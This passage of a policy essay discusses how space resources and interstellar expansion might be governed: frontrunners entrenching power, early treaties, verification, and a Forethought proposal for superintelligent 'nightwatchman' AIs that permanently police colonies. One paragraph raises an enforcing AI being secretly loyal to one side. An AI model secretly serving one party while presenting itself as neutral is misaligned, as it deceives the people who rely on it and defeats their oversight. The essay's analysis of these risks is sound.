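A frontrunner could also use its lead to make its position more secure. Forethought describes a government that can expect to stay in power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure the next forty. Advanced medicine might let its leaders live indefinitely, so they could expect to enjoy the results themselves. They might even think it irresponsible to share power with people whose values they considered dangerous.

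Conscience or pride in having acted well could still restrain such a frontrunner. The Antarctic and lunar cases do not show how strong these motives would be, because restraint also served both superpowers' interests. Anyone who did not want to rely on the winner's goodwill would have to act before the race was decided.

### Agreeing before anyone is far ahead

While each side thinks it might lose, each has something to gain from a promise that the winner will share. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position when they agreed not to claim the Moon. 80,000 Hours gives another reason to expect early agreement on the distant future. A country is less likely than humanity to survive for a very long time, so governments care little about who gets the stars in a million years. They might use votes on that question to show goodwill, though there is little evidence that they do.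 The same indifference could make them careless about enforcing any agreement.

An agreement to delay could be harder to get. Companies want profits from space soon, governments want reconnaissance and security, and neither will wait if a rival doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest weaker or more limited rules, such as banning the use of some resources, requiring UN approval before anyone claims or uses them, or limiting how many objects anyone sends into orbit. Clear rules might help even without a world police force, because other countries would be more likely to intervene against an obvious violation while they still could.

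The rules could also take effect only when they were needed. One proposal would start them when the space economy reached 1 percent of Earth's. Governments might accept this easily today, since the rules would not bind them for years. But the space economy would then need fewer than seven doublings to match Earth's present economy. That would take less than seven years if it doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month, which would leave little time to settle how the rules worked.

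MacAskill also favours agreements with an expiry date, arguing that nobody yet knows the right way to use space. His example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones began after five years, and the results took effect four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join. But a frontrunner could keep its promise until the agreement expired and then refuse to renew it.

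### Checking and enforcing the promise

Governments can check promises about factories and power stations more easily than promises about software. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that the United States could pledge to build only a certain amount of new power generation each year. China could watch whether it did and respond in kind. Because the two countries would face the same choice every year, each could punish cheating by speeding up, which makes cooperation easier than in a single prisoner's dilemma. This works only while the side that fell behind could still catch up, and with very fast growth, one successful year of cheating might put it too far behind.

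Power generation in space would also be harder to monitor than power stations on Earth, since thin solar collectors can be almost invisible. Inspectors would probably have to visit mines and factories in space, as they visit Antarctic stations. The Outer Space Treaty provides for visits to bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but Barentine and Venkatesan note that the treaty has no real means of enforcement and no mechanism to settle disputes definitively among its 118 parties.

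AI might make promises more reliable. Two countries could build their automated armed forces to obey a treaty and let each other verify this, or they could have a separate AI system that both trusted enforce it. A later president could not then withdraw just by giving written notice. But the countries might also be stuck with the treaty if both came to regret it. And a frontrunner would have to agree to this before its lead was secure, when its rivals would find it hardest to check that the AI was not secretly loyal to one side.

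### Consent to leave the solar system

The most specific proposal, from MacAskill and Moorhouse, is to allow missions to other stars only with a high degree of international consensus. A new space treaty could include this rule, perhaps with an exception for missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. They think the rule might meet little opposition, because hardly anyone working on space law is paying attention to the issue. A frontrunner would also give up very little at first. It could still use the solar system, and it would lose less than one part in 100 million of the reachable universe by waiting a few decades for consent.

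Consent at the start would not control what happened after a probe arrived. Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stay more powerful than anyone else in the new colony. It would stop the colony from seizing other people's resources, building weapons that could destroy other star systems, and creating suffering on an enormous scale. It would also let no new probe leave without a copy of itself, and could block wasteful races between colonies. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

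The proposal would make restraint enforceable at distances too great for punishment after the fact to work, but it would also put every colony under permanent surveillance. A bad rule could last for a very long time, and a flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen could endanger every settlement at once. Different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose its own idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Forethought would also delay launches until people had thought carefully about the rules, and a frontrunner would have to agree to that delay while it could still leave without permission.
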